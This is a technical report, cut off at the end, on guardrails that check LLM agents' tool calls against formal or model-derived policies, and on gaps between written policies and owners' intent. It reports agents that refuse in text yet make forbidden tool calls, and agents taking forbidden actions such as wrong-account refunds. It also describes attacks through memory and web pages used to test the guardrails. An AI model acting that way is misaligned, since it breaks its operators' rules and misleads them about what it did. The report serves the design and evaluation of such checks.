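# Guardrails that check the actions of LLM agents, and their assumption that the written policy is right

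## What an action guardrail does and where its policy comes from

An action guardrail is software that checks each action of a language-model agent before it takes effect. An agent here is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as functions that refund an order, send an email or query a database. The model produces a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and its arguments, for ordinary code to run. Before the code runs it, the guardrail compares the call with a policy, a set of rules on what the agent may do and when. The guardrail then allows the call, blocks it, alters it or passes it to a person.

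Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, trace the idea of action guardrails to two computer security principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. Least privilege means that a program holds only the permissions it needs, and complete mediation means that the system checks every access at the point of use. A conventional program makes the calls its author wrote, but an agent may propose any call its tools accept, because it misread the task or because an attacker hid an instruction in a document it opened.

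Much of the evidence on these guardrails comes from simulated customer service. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop and an airline, each with a database, tools for reading and changing it, and a policy document for the agent to follow. The airline has 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. A second language model plays the customer from a script that the agent cannot see. Yao and colleagues revised each script over repeated trial runs until they were satisfied that it allowed only one outcome, so that a program could score the runs. A run scores 1 if the final database is identical to the annotated one and the agent's messages contain the required facts, and 0 otherwise. Because an agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time, the benchmark also measures pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. The scoring can miss policy violations, which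 matters for guardrails. For example, an agent that processes a return without first asking the customer to confirm has broken the policy but can still score 1. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools.

### One tool call, from proposal to execution

Suppose that a passenger of the simulated airline complains about a late flight, and the agent proposes to send a $50 certificate. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes how its monitor, FORGE, handles such a call. Code around the agent's tools intercepts the call and suspends it. The monitor finds the message that led to the call and waits until its own record of events has caught up with that message. It then gathers the tool and its arguments, the authenticated identity behind the request, and the earlier messages and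 tool results that may have influenced the call, and evaluates the rules over these facts. If any rule denies the call, the monitor blocks it, even if another rule allows it, and returns the reason to the agent. If no rule denies the call and at least one allows it, the call runs. If no rule does either, a default applies.

The monitor needs the earlier events because whether a call is acceptable rarely depends on the call alone. Palumbo and colleagues give the example of an outgoing email, which is harmless if its text depends only on a public document and dangerous if it depends on both an untrusted document and a confidential file. Likewise, the same certificate call for the same amount is right for one passenger and wrong for another, depending on what the reservation shows and what the passenger has asked for.

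Guardrails that use a language model as the checker take similar inputs, although their designers disagree about how much to show it. The checker in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) receives the user's request, up to 20 earlier steps, the tool call's complete arguments, and the tool's description with notes on its effects, but not the agent's own reasoning. *OSGuard* (2026), a guardrail for agents that operate a computer's interface, gives its checker the original instruction, the current state of the interface and the proposed action. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) adds a short profile of the user, so that the same action can be routine for one person and need confirmation for another.

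Guardrails also differ in what happens after they block an action. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, a block ends the run. In *OSGuard*, the guardrail returns a short explanation and the agent proposes another action from the same state, until an action is approved or a fixed budget runs out. The template in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) lets the agent either give up the request or propose a corrected call, which the guardrail then checks. The agent does any rewriting in these designs, but a guardrail can also change a call itself. For example, FORGE can add a credential to an outgoing web request.

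Chen and colleagues send doubtful calls to a person. Their guard assigns a probability to each of three verdicts: execute, ask and refuse. It refuses whenever refusal is the most probable. Otherwise it computes

q = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask))

and runs the call if q reaches a threshold that the operator sets. An operator can set the threshold high for a system of health records, where nearly every change needs confirmation, and low for a personal scratchpad, without retraining the guard.

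### Filters on text and rules in the prompt

Text filters check words instead of actions. Llama Guard, for example, is a language model that classifies a chatbot's inputs and outputs by category of harm. *AgentTrust* (2026) objects that its verdict on a command to erase a whole disk will depend on the surrounding words, not on whether the command can be undone. Such a filter also can't tell whether the $50 certificate is a mistake, because the instruction to send it contains nothing harmful and the answer depends on a flight record that the filter doesn't receive.

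An operator also cannot infer from a model's written refusal what the model will do with its tools. *Mind the GAP* (2026) documents interactions in which a model declines a request in text but carries it out through a tool call. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, 211 of 266 refusals by GPT-5.2 came with a forbidden call. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models matched versions of harmful requests, in plain chat and with tools available. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, 10 to 52 per cent led to an unsafe call in the ordinary version with tools. Some of the difference may come from the wording, since the prompts with tools named particular tools and the chat prompts did not.

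The easiest remedy is to write the rules into the prompt, which helps some models more than others. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, explicit safety reminders cut the share of chat refusals that turned into unsafe calls from 25 to 3 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63 to 39 per cent for Qwen3-14B, and barely changed it for Mistral 7B. *Mind the GAP* reports 219 such cases across six models that persisted despite similar prompts.

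Stronger models do better, but they may still not follow a policy given in the prompt. Palumbo and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks of τ²-bench, four times each, with and without their monitor. The agents had the full policy in the prompt either way, so the difference measures what the monitor added. With the monitor, average task success rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent on the airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent on the retail tasks. The retail gain is small, and the stronger reason for a guardrail there is that a blocked call does not run, however the model interpreted its instructions.

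### Where the policy comes from

Someone must first write the policy, usually in ordinary language. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists user prompts, system prompts and regulations as sources of requirements. But provable enforcement needs rules in a formal language with exact meanings, normally over a fixed vocabulary of actions. A developer can translate the text by hand, or a language model can translate it into code. Some guardrails skip the translation and have a model read the written rules at each check.

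Any action guardrail is only as good as the policy it enforces. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the guarantees of existing enforcement systems as conditional on the policy being correct. Palumbo and colleagues list the same condition among their assumptions, so their guarantee does not cover unsafe actions that the policy permits.

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026) argue in *PolicyBank* that the written policy often fails to match what the organization wants. Their leading example is a rule from the fictional airline in τ-bench. The agent may send a certificate worth $50 per traveller if the customer complains of a delay "and wants to change or cancel the reservation". Choi and colleagues infer from the benchmark's annotated answers that the airline wants to compensate delayed passengers whether or not they change anything, as long as they have silver or gold status or travel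 insurance. In one of their test cases, a silver member in a party of three complains about a delay and turns down every offer to rebook. The rule as written gives her nothing, but the expected answer is a $150 certificate.

### The gap between two policies

To make the difference exact, Choi and colleagues borrow a definition from access control. Let Σ be the set of states, where a state covers the database records, the conversation so far and the configuration of the system. Let A be the set of possible tool calls with their arguments. A policy is then a function

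ψ : Σ × A → {permit, deny}

and it accepts a run if it permits every call in the state in which the agent made it. Two such functions matter. The written policy, π_spec, is the one that follows from the documents, prompts and business rules. The requirement, π_req, is the one that the policy's owner wants, written down or not. The policy gap is the set of situations and calls on which they disagree:

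Gap(π_spec, π_req) = {(σ, a) : π_spec(σ, a) ≠ π_req(σ, a)}

For the call that sends a certificate, the four combinations look like this.

| | Requirement permits | Requirement denies |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy permits | An insured passenger with a delayed flight asks to change it. The certificate is right on both counts. | The example has no such case. A looser rule would produce one, for instance a rule that paid on any complaint without a check that the flight was late. |
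| Written policy denies | The silver member with a delayed flight keeps her booking. The rule bars a payment that the airline wants to make. | A passenger whose flight was on time asks for money. Both withhold it. |

The gap consists of the upper right and lower left cells. In one, actions the owner wants stopped get through, and in the other, actions the owner wants done are blocked.

An agent can therefore fail in two ways. In an execution failure, it breaks the written policy because it reasons badly or overlooks a rule. In a specification failure, which Choi and colleagues call an alignment failure, it violates the requirement by following the written policy. An action guardrail addresses execution failures. It doesn't help with specification failures because it enforces the same flawed policy, and it can make matters worse in the lower left cell, where it would block the payment if an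 agent did offer the silver member her money.

The definitions cover only the calls that an agent makes, so they don't fully fit the example, where the agent's mistake with the silver member is failing to make a call. The requirement may permit every call the agent did make in that run. The benchmark still catches the failure because the final database lacks the certificate. A guardrail doesn't check the final database, and it has nothing to inspect until the agent proposes an action.

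### Four parts of one assumption

Choi and colleagues criticize enforcement frameworks for assuming that the specification is complete and correct. That assumption has several parts, and each can fail while the others hold. The four-part division below is this report's own.

A policy is complete if it decides every case, and unambiguous if it has only one reading. The airline's rule on modifying a booking is arguably ambiguous. It forbids a change of destination, and a passenger who wants to fly into JFK instead of LaGuardia is changing the destination if "destination" means the airport, but not if it means the city. Choi and colleagues class this case as a missing exception, which is also defensible. A policy is correct if it matches the requirement. The $50 rule is worded clearly enough but does not match its requirement.

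Finally, a policy is truthful if what it states or assumes about the world and the tools is true. In τ-bench, the tools reject a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, but the booking tool does not calculate the passenger's free baggage allowance, so the agent has to enter the number of paid bags itself. If a policy's author wrongly believed that the tool enforced the allowance, the policy could state clearly what to do in every case, exactly as the airline wanted, and the airline would still lose baggage fees.

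The formal definition assumes the first two parts. It treats the written policy as a function, which gives exactly one output for every input, so it assumes that the text decides every case in exactly one way. The definition leaves open whether the policy is correct, meaning that the gap is empty. Choi and colleagues use the word "complete" for this. Truthfulness concerns the state σ, because a guardrail can only apply its rules to the state it has on record.

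### When no rule applies

Real policies leave many cases uncovered, and the definition has no third value for those cases, so a guardrail's builder must choose a default. In the worked example in *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), an agent copies a confidential file, and the monitor allows it because no rule matches. Palumbo and colleagues leave the choice to each deployment. Allowing by default naturally suits a list of prohibitions, and denying by default suits a list of permissions. Builders must also decide what happens when the checker crashes or times out. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* blocks the call in both cases.

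The default alone can decide the $50 case. Choi and colleagues read the airline's "if" as "only if", so that the rule bars payment to a passenger who keeps her booking. But the sentence can also be read as permitting payment to one group of passengers without addressing the rest. On that reading, the default applies to the silver member, and the agent could pay her if the guardrail allows unlisted calls but not if it denies them. Two careful developers could therefore encode the same sentence and reach different decisions about her $150.

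## Rules written by developers and enforced by a program

Once a person has written a rule in a formal language, an ordinary program can apply it to every tool call, and it gives the same answer whenever the call and the state are the same. In *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents*, Hong, She and colleagues call these guardrails symbolic and contrast them with neural guardrails, in which a language model or another learned classifier judges the call. A neural guardrail can make violations rarer, but nobody can prove that it will never let one through. Hong and colleagues argue that businesses need the stronger assurance of symbolic guardrails where even a rare mistake does serious harm, as when an agent that manages health records prescribes a drug the patient must not take.

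The assurance covers only the rule the developer wrote. The rules a developer can write depend on the framework. Some rule languages can refer to little beyond the proposed call, while others can also refer to earlier calls and to the database.

### Triggers, checks and enforcement actions

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language in which a rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement action. The trigger is an event, such as a proposed action, a change in the environment or the end of the task. The check is a list of conditions, and the rule takes effect only if all of them hold. In their introductory example, a user tells an agent with access to financial tools to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, so the payment should go through, but the user may one day have a colleague called Bob as well. They therefore add a rule:

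```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

When the agent proposes a transfer, AgentSpec intercepts the call and runs the check. The exclamation mark means "not", so if the recipient is a family member, the condition is false and the transfer runs. Otherwise, AgentSpec pauses the agent and asks the user to confirm.

A rule can also stop the action, run a different action that the developer chose in advance, or have a language model re-examine the situation. In the last case, the rule guarantees only that the re-examination happens, because what happens next depends on the model's output.

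The developer supplies the code behind conditions such as `is_to_family_member`, so a rule's meaning depends heavily on code outside the rule. A reviewer who reads the five lines above can't tell whether that code checks a verified list of relatives or just compares surnames.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that run code, simulated household robots and self-driving cars. It prevented over 90 per cent of unsafe code executions, all hazardous actions in ten categories of robot task, and every breach of traffic law in the driving scenarios. They reported that it added a delay of milliseconds.

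The available test of AgentSpec in customer service comes from the developers of a competing framework. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated the policies of τ-bench into AgentSpec's language and compared AgentSpec with their own framework. With Qwen3-32B as the agent, the share of ordinary retail tasks in which the agent broke no rule rose from 38 per cent without a guardrail to 84 per cent with AgentSpec. The share that it completed without breaking a rule rose from 26 to 37 per cent. On the airline tasks, these shares rose from 35 to 79 per cent and from 17 to 39 per cent. The average task took 409 seconds with AgentSpec instead of 333, but the checks themselves may not explain the difference, because an agent usually has to take further steps after an action is blocked.

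Some violations still got through. In one run, the agent identified the customer properly and then tried to open someone else's order. Kamath and colleagues say that AgentSpec cannot express conditions on the data behind a tool. But developers write AgentSpec's conditions as code, and a condition that looked up the order's owner might have caught this call. The result may therefore reflect the rules Kamath and colleagues wrote as much as the limits of AgentSpec.

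Wang and colleagues say that rules can be "manually defined or automatically generated for user review and approval". A user who reviews generated rules may have many flaws to catch. When the researchers had OpenAI's o1 model generate the rules for the robots, about 96 per cent of the actions that the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed 29 per cent of the hazards. The generated driving rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios.

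### A certificate that the program correctly withholds

AgentSpec's syntax is simple enough to show what happens to the airline's $50 rule. A developer who reads "if the customer wants to change or cancel" as "only if" could write:

```
rule @compensation_needs_change
trigger send_certificate
check complains_about_delay
      !wants_to_change_or_cancel
enforce stop
end
```

The silver member with a party of three reports that her flight was late. The agent looks up the reservation, confirms the delay and offers her other flights, but she turns them all down. The agent then proposes a $150 certificate. The proposal matches the trigger, so AgentSpec checks the two conditions. The first is true because she is complaining about a delay, and the second is true because she doesn't want to change or cancel, so AgentSpec stops the call.

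The program evaluated both conditions correctly and combined them as the language prescribes. But the customer doesn't get the $150 that the airline wants her to have, and neither will any customer like her, because the program applies the rule the same way every time. Anyone who measures how well the guardrail works by counting blocked calls will also count this one as a prevented violation.

A softer enforcement action might not help. If the developer replaced `stop` with `user_inspection` in a customer-service agent, the user inspecting the action would be the customer, who would readily confirm a payment to herself. The developer would have to send the case to a member of staff instead.

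AgentSpec intervenes only when a rule's conditions hold, so any action that no rule covers can go ahead. The rule above doesn't limit the certificate's amount, for example, so a passenger who does want to change her flight could receive one for $5,000 unless the developer thought to add a second rule.

### Permissions on tools and their arguments

Progent, a framework by Shi, He and colleagues, applies the principle of least privilege. Its rules are permissions, written as symbolic constraints on which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. A permission could cap the size of a certificate, which would close the $5,000 loophole. But conditions on the arguments alone cannot settle the compensation case, because the same call can be right for one passenger and wrong for another.

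The permissions can change after the developer writes them. Kamath and colleagues list Progent among the languages for safe agents and describe its technique as dynamic rewriting of the specification by a language model. In deployments that use this feature, the developer and the model both write the rules that are enforced.

*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared Progent with its own guardrail on 278 tasks from τ²-Bench, using five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Without a guardrail, a forbidden call took effect in 28 of the 1,390 runs. With Progent, this happened in 36 runs, a difference that chance could explain, and task success fell from 72.7 to 66.9 per cent.

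This is weak evidence against Progent. Sankar and colleagues counted the calls that broke LeanGuard's rules, and a guardrail with different rules can't be expected to stop all of them. They acknowledge that LeanGuard's own count was zero by construction.

### Rules about earlier events

The retail policy in τ-bench requires the agent to confirm who the customer is, by email or by name and zip code, before it does anything else. To enforce such a requirement, a guardrail has to know what happened earlier. Agent-C, the framework that Kamath and colleagues built, keeps a trace of the calls so far, with their arguments, their outputs and the relevant database values. A developer can then write rules about order. In one of their examples, the agent may open an order only if it has already looked up a customer by email, the lookup succeeded and that customer owns the order. Such a rule has the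 form Before(P, φ₁, P′, φ₂), which stands for

∀t [ call t uses tool P and satisfies φ₁ ⇒ ∃t′ < t such that call t′ uses tool P′ and satisfies φ₂ ]

where φ₂ may also refer to the later call. In the example, P opens the order and P′ looks up the customer. The condition φ₁ is always true, so the rule covers every order, and φ₂ requires that the lookup returned the order's owner. The language has similar predicates for what must come after a call, for sequences of calls, and for conditions on every call or on at least one.

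Rules about what an agent must do later are harder to check. For example, if an agent must close every file it opens, opening a file leaves the rule unmet until the agent closes it. A guardrail that blocked every call that left a rule unmet would never let the agent open a file. Agent-C therefore checks whether the trace could still continue in a way that satisfies the specification. It translates the trace τ and the specification Ψ into logic and passes τ ∧ Ψ to a solver, a program that determines whether a formula can be true. If the formula can be true, Agent-C allows the call.

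When the agent tries to finish, Agent-C adds an end marker and checks the formula again. If a file is still open, the formula can no longer be satisfied, and the run ends with an error. Agent-C can therefore detect that the agent failed to make a call, which a check on proposed calls alone cannot do. This would not easily help the silver member, though, because the "after" predicate, as Kamath and colleagues define it, places conditions only on the arguments of calls. A developer could not directly write a rule that requires a payment when a flight record shows a delay.

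Agent-C also checks calls earlier than the other frameworks, while the model is still generating them. With an open-weight model, it can steer generation piece by piece. The model writes the tool's name and then its arguments, and if an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C discards it and has the model rewrite only that argument. Once the call is complete, Agent-C fetches the database values that the rules mention and queries the solver. If the solver rejects the call, Agent-C deletes the text back to the tool's name and lets the model try again, with a penalty on repeating the same violation. After a fixed number of attempts, it substitutes a harmless call that records an error message for the model to read.

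Piecewise correction requires probabilities that commercial providers do not expose, so with their models Agent-C rejects the whole call and prompts again. Both methods enforce the specification, but agents complete fewer tasks with reprompting. In tests by Kamath and colleagues using piecewise correction, Qwen3-8B completed 42.1 per cent of retail tasks without a violation, compared with 36.5 per cent using reprompting.

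Agent-C was tested on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, three times each, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the customer. The figures below are percentages of ordinary tasks, without and with Agent-C. Safe success means the agent completed the task without breaking any rule.

| Agent and domain | No violation, without | No violation, with | Safe success, without | Safe success, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
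| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7 | 100 | 25.5 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3 | 100 | 17.3 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0 | 100 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 | 100 | 42.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9 | 100 | 71.0 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 | 100 | 38.0 | 42.8 |

Safe success counts a completed task only if the agent broke no rules, so the gains do not mean that agents complete more tasks overall. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran the airline tasks, Agent-C removed violations from 30 per cent of its runs, but safe success rose by only 1.5 points, so nearly all of those runs must still have failed for some other reason.

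Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 retail and 17 airline tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden, such as a refund to the wrong account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the forbidden action in 29 per cent of the retail tasks without a guardrail and in none with Agent-C. With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C increased the average time for an ordinary task by 44 per cent, to 480 seconds.

Kamath and colleagues' refund rule shows how a formal translation can differ from the written policy. The policy says that a refund must go to the original payment method or to "an existing gift card", which they take to mean one in the customer's account. The formal condition accepts a payment method if it matches the original or if its identifier contains the text "gift_card". They call this a faithful translation, but the condition as printed does not check whose gift card it is. In τ-bench this probably does no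 harm, because the tools reject any payment method that is missing from the customer's profile. Without that check, a shop could send refunds to a stranger's gift card, and the solver would approve them.

Kamath and colleagues wrote their specification by hand and concede that this takes expertise many practitioners lack. They therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a second version of the retail rules from the policy text, a worked example and a list of available database checks. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, both versions gave 100 per cent of runs without a violation and a safe success rate of 42.1 per cent. They do not say who is responsible if a specification misstates the policy. Their theorem guarantees that each call Agent-C returns complies with the specification, whatever the specification contains.

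Where information came from can matter as well as the order of past events. FORGE, the monitor by Palumbo and colleagues that Hong and colleagues list as PCAS, tracks this with rules over recorded events. Developers write the rules in a language derived from Datalog, in which a rule derives new facts from recorded ones. If the record shows that a summary depends on a confidential file and an email depends on the summary, one rule can derive that the email depends on the file, and a second can deny the email for that reason. Palumbo and colleagues assume that the policy is correct, so whoever writes the rules is responsible for it.

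### A proof about the checker

A checking program can itself have bugs. LeanGuard addresses that risk by using Lean 4, a programming language in which one can also state theorems about programs and have the computer verify the proofs. Its policies consist of permits, requirements and forbids, and a call runs under this condition:

allow ⇔ (at least one permit holds) ∧ (every applicable requirement holds) ∧ (no applicable forbid holds) ∧ (the evaluation raises no error)

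LeanGuard thus blocks any tool for which the developer wrote no permit, the opposite of AgentSpec's default. The final clause prevents a condition such as "the customer has not yet used this offer" from coming out true only because the record is missing. Rules can also refer to the past, for instance by requiring that the agent has read an order's status before it changes the order.

Sankar and colleagues define what a policy means in temporal logic, separately from the program that evaluates it, and prove that the program allows a call exactly when that definition is satisfied. Lean verifies the proofs once, when the developer builds the policy, so no call has to wait for a proof. The theorem guarantees that the program applies its rules correctly, but not that the rules match the airline's document or that the document matches what the airline wants.

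Sankar and colleagues wrote 45 rules in 583 lines for the three domains of τ²-Bench, covering only the requirements that a check on tool calls can enforce. A language model drafted the rules from the policy text, and they corrected the drafts by hand. Even so, they count two rules as stricter than the policy. One of these, which allows the agent to modify each retail order at most once, stopped 158 calls in their tests.

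Each task ran once without a guardrail, once with LeanGuard and a bare denial, and once with LeanGuard and an explanation of the denial. In the 28 runs mentioned earlier, unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the database. With LeanGuard there were none. Task success fell from 72.7 per cent without a guardrail to 68.9 per cent with a bare denial and 70.9 per cent with an explanation. The drop with an explanation is not statistically significant.

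The average hides a drop in retail, where success with explanations fell from 73.9 to 66.0 per cent. In each of the other domains, it rose by about two and a half points. In a repeat with one model and four runs per task, retail success fell by more, from 86.9 to 75.0 per cent. The overly strict rule on modifying orders also applies to retail and may explain part of the drop, although Sankar and colleagues did not test this.

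Qwen3.8-27B also judged whether each run had broken the original policy document. It flagged 9.7 per cent of unguarded runs and 6.5 per cent of runs with LeanGuard and explanations. Some of the remaining flags were errors by the judge. Others concerned real requirements that the Lean rules leave out, such as the limit on the total extra data a telecom customer may buy. A run can therefore follow the formal policy and still break the original document.

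Results on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, show how much a policy can interfere with legitimate work. Sankar and colleagues gave the agents permission to read data but not to change any. The success rate of attacks in which the malicious instruction came directly from the user fell from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent. But success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent, because many of them require the agent to book, trade or file something. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely require such actions, success on them did not change.

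Sankar and colleagues report no delay for ordinary checks. They are more explicit about the policy than the others. Their guarantee is relative to the reviewed specification, and they write that "errors or omissions" in drafting and correcting it "are not caught by the proofs".

### Repairing a denied call

Because a LeanGuard policy is itself a Lean program, Lean can also search for a permitted version of a call that the policy denies. Let x be the proposed arguments and C a finite list of candidate replacements. A repair is an x′ for which

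∃x′ ∈ C : EditOK(x, x′) ∧ D(x′) = allow

where D is LeanGuard's decision and EditOK specifies which changes preserve what the user wanted. Suppose that an account has used 60 units of a budget of 100 and the agent proposes to spend 70. If the task allows a smaller amount, Lean can propose 40. It tries up to 32 candidates in order of preference and returns the first one that it can prove the policy admits.

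Sankar and colleagues ran this search on 1,613 recorded denials after the conversations had ended. Changing the call's arguments could in principle have fixed 252 of them, and Lean found a proven repair for 88, in a median of two milliseconds per denial. In 64 cases the repair would have sent a refund to the original payment method, and in 18 it would have charged a flight change to a card instead of a travel certificate. The agents never received these repairs, so their effect on task success is unknown. In 22 cases, however, the agent later made the same correction by itself. Of those tasks, 16 succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66, so the search seems to find the corrections that successful agents make.

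Searching for other arguments would not help the silver member. The compensation rule in LeanGuard's airline policy stopped 38 calls in the tests, and none of them were among the 252 denied calls that other arguments could fix. If a rule makes payment depend on whether the customer wants to change her booking, changing the amount will not satisfy it. When the search does succeed, the proof shows that the policy allows the new call. If the policy is wrong, Lean can replace a call that the owner wanted with one that the owner did not want, and still prove that the policy allows it.

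### How much of a policy a program can enforce

The rates of violation in these studies are hard to compare because the models differ and the studies count different things. Kamath and colleagues found that an unguarded Qwen3-8B broke a rule in 77 per cent of ordinary retail tasks, while Sankar and colleagues found forbidden calls that took effect in 2 per cent of their unguarded runs. Kamath and colleagues count it as a violation when an agent reads an order before identifying the customer. Sankar and colleagues count only calls that changed the database, and their figure omits most cases of missing consent, which they could not reconstruct afterwards.

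All of these frameworks need a policy precise enough to formalize, but often no such policy exists. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent safety and security and found that 85 per cent give the agent no concrete policy. Some have no policy, and others state only a goal, such as "Maintain highest level of discretion and security", which no program can check. τ-bench is among the exceptions. One of its rules, for example, forbids the agent to help if the customer has already flown part of the trip.

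Where benchmarks for specialized agents do have concrete policies, Hong and colleagues judge that symbolic guardrails can enforce 74 per cent of the requirements, mostly with simple, lightweight checks. The $50 rule takes six lines of AgentSpec. Hong and colleagues measured whether a program could enforce each requirement, not whether the policy's owner would want it enforced.

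## Checks that a language model derives from a policy document

Writing formal rules by hand takes expertise, and a company has to revise them whenever its policy changes. A language model can do some of this work from the policy document. Some guardrails use a model to turn the document into checks before the agent is deployed, while others use one to interpret the policy each time the agent proposes an action.

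Both designs can go wrong in two ways. The first is a translation error, in which the check misstates the document. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) had GPT 5.4 write a checklist from the policy of the simulated airline in τ²-Bench. The checklist gave gold members in business class three free bags instead of the four in the policy. An agent that allowed such a passenger a fourth free bag would follow the policy but fail the check.

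In the second case, the check matches the document, but the document is wrong. A perfect translation of the airline's $50 rule, read as "only if", denies the silver member her $150. Comparing the check with the document can reveal a translation error, but it can't reveal this mistake because the two agree. A translation error can even cancel out the document's mistake, since a model that misread the $50 rule generously would pay her.

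### Rules extracted from handbooks

Chen, Kang and Li (2025) built ShieldAgent, an early guardrail of this kind for agents that operate websites. They used GPT-4o, so their results from March 2025 are weak evidence of how well current models would perform.

ShieldAgent starts from documents such as the EU AI Act or the handbook of the software company GitLab. GPT-4o extracts individual policies, each with its definitions, its scope, the wording of the restriction and a reference to the source. It then translates each policy into linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. From GitLab's ban on handling confidential information without authorization, for example, it derived this rule on deletion:

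(confidential ∧ ¬authorized) ⇒ ¬delete

GPT-4o then revises the rules by alternating between two steps. It first corrects rules against the original definitions, splits compound rules and replaces vague conditions with observable ones, then merges duplicates. The process stops when nothing changes or a budget runs out, and human experts may then correct the result. Finally, ShieldAgent groups the rules by action, so that it retrieves only the rules about deletion when an agent proposes to delete something.

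When the agent proposes an action, a model plans how to find out whether each condition holds, for instance by searching the earlier steps or calling a content-moderation service. A program then checks the rules. Although the rules exist in advance, the result of the check still depends on what a model concludes about the situation.

Chen and colleagues don't treat the rules as absolute. Some of them "may be inaccurate", they write, and enforcing every rule strictly could cause many false blocks. Each rule r therefore has a weight θ_r. ShieldAgent compares two possible worlds, one in which the agent takes the action and one in which it does not, with all other conditions the same. The probability of each world is

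P(world) = (1/Z) · exp( Σ_r θ_r · [the world satisfies r] )

where the square bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and Z normalizes the probabilities. ShieldAgent allows the action if

P(action) − P(no action) ≥ ε

for a threshold ε that the operator sets.

Suppose that an unauthorized user wants to delete a confidential file, that only the rule above applies, and that its weight is 2. Deleting the file breaks the rule and keeping it satisfies the rule, so the two probabilities are 0.12 and 0.88 and the difference is −0.76. With a threshold of −0.5, ShieldAgent blocks the deletion. If training had lowered the weight to 0.2, the difference would be −0.10 and the deletion would go ahead, although the rule still forbids it.

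ShieldAgent learns the weights of its rules from actions labelled safe or unsafe. If the policy's owner supplied the labels, training could reduce the weight of a rule that the owner doesn't want, whether the model mistranslated the document or the document itself was wrong. Labels that annotators base on the document can help only with mistranslations.

To test ShieldAgent, Chen and colleagues assembled 3,110 recorded runs on six web platforms, half safe and half unsafe. They produced the unsafe runs by attacking a web agent, either through its memory or through the pages it visited, so that it broke at least one of the extracted policies. Human annotators reviewed the labels. ShieldAgent classified 90.4 per cent of runs correctly under the memory attacks and 91.7 per cent under the web-page attacks. GPT-4o with the whole policy in its prompt scored 73.3 and 75.8 per cent. When GPT-4o checked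 every rule in turn, its accuracy rose to about 82 per cent, but it wrongly flagged 15 to 18 per cent of safe runs, compared with 4 to 6 per cent for ShieldAgent. ShieldAgent was slower than the single prompt, taking over 30 seconds per run rather than 6 to 7.

Chen and colleagues also attached ShieldAgent to a working agent and measured what share of its successful tasks complied with the policies. On GitLab, the share rose from 22.8 to 50.7 per cent, so about half of the successful tasks still broke a policy.

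Because the attacks targeted extracted policies, the benchmark may share extraction errors with the guardrail it tests, unless the annotators caught them. The prompt that asks GPT-4o for rules contains an error of this sort. It instructs the model to express "only authorized users can access personal data" as

(authorized ∧ legitimate need) ⇒ access

This formula means that authorized users with a legitimate need do access the data, and it places no limit on anyone else. The implication should be reversed, so that access implies authorization. The GitLab rule on deletion has the correct direction, so the faulty example may have done little harm. But a guardrail that enforced the formula as written would let unauthorized users access the data.

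Chen and colleagues acknowledge that freshly extracted rules "may not fully capture the original constraints", so they revise the rules. The revision steps compare the rules with the source document and with each other, which would not correct a mistake in the document itself.

### Generated code and what a proof covers

Other systems turn the document into code. ToolGuard (Zwerdling and colleagues, 2025) generates Python guards for the airline's tools. According to Kang and colleagues, each guard is a chain of smaller checks, one per rule, which may look up a customer or reservation. If a check fails, the agent receives a fixed error message. The solver-aided method of Winston, Winston and Just (2026) translates the policy into logical formulas and uses a solver called Z3 to determine whether a call's arguments satisfy them.

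Accounts conflict on whether these two systems can use the conversation. According to Kang and colleagues, neither reads it, so neither can check whether a customer has confirmed a booking. *PolicyGuide* (2026), which presents another competing system, states that both can use the conversation history but intervene only when the agent proposes a guarded call. Kang and colleagues add that even when a decision is deterministic or formally checked, the generated code or formulas may not capture the original policy.

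In *VeriGuard*, Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025) went further and tried to prove the generated code correct. VeriGuard starts from a safety request in ordinary language and a description of the agent, including its task and the data available to it. From these, a model writes three things: a Python function that returns allow or deny with a reason, a list of the arguments the function needs, and a set of constraints on how the function must behave.

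VeriGuard then refines these outputs in three stages. In validation, a model looks for ambiguities, hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and puts questions to the user. If no user is available, a model picks the most plausible answers itself. In testing, a model writes test cases and the function goes back for correction until it passes them or reaches a limit on attempts. In verification, a program called Nagini tries to prove the statement

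{C_pre} p {C_post}

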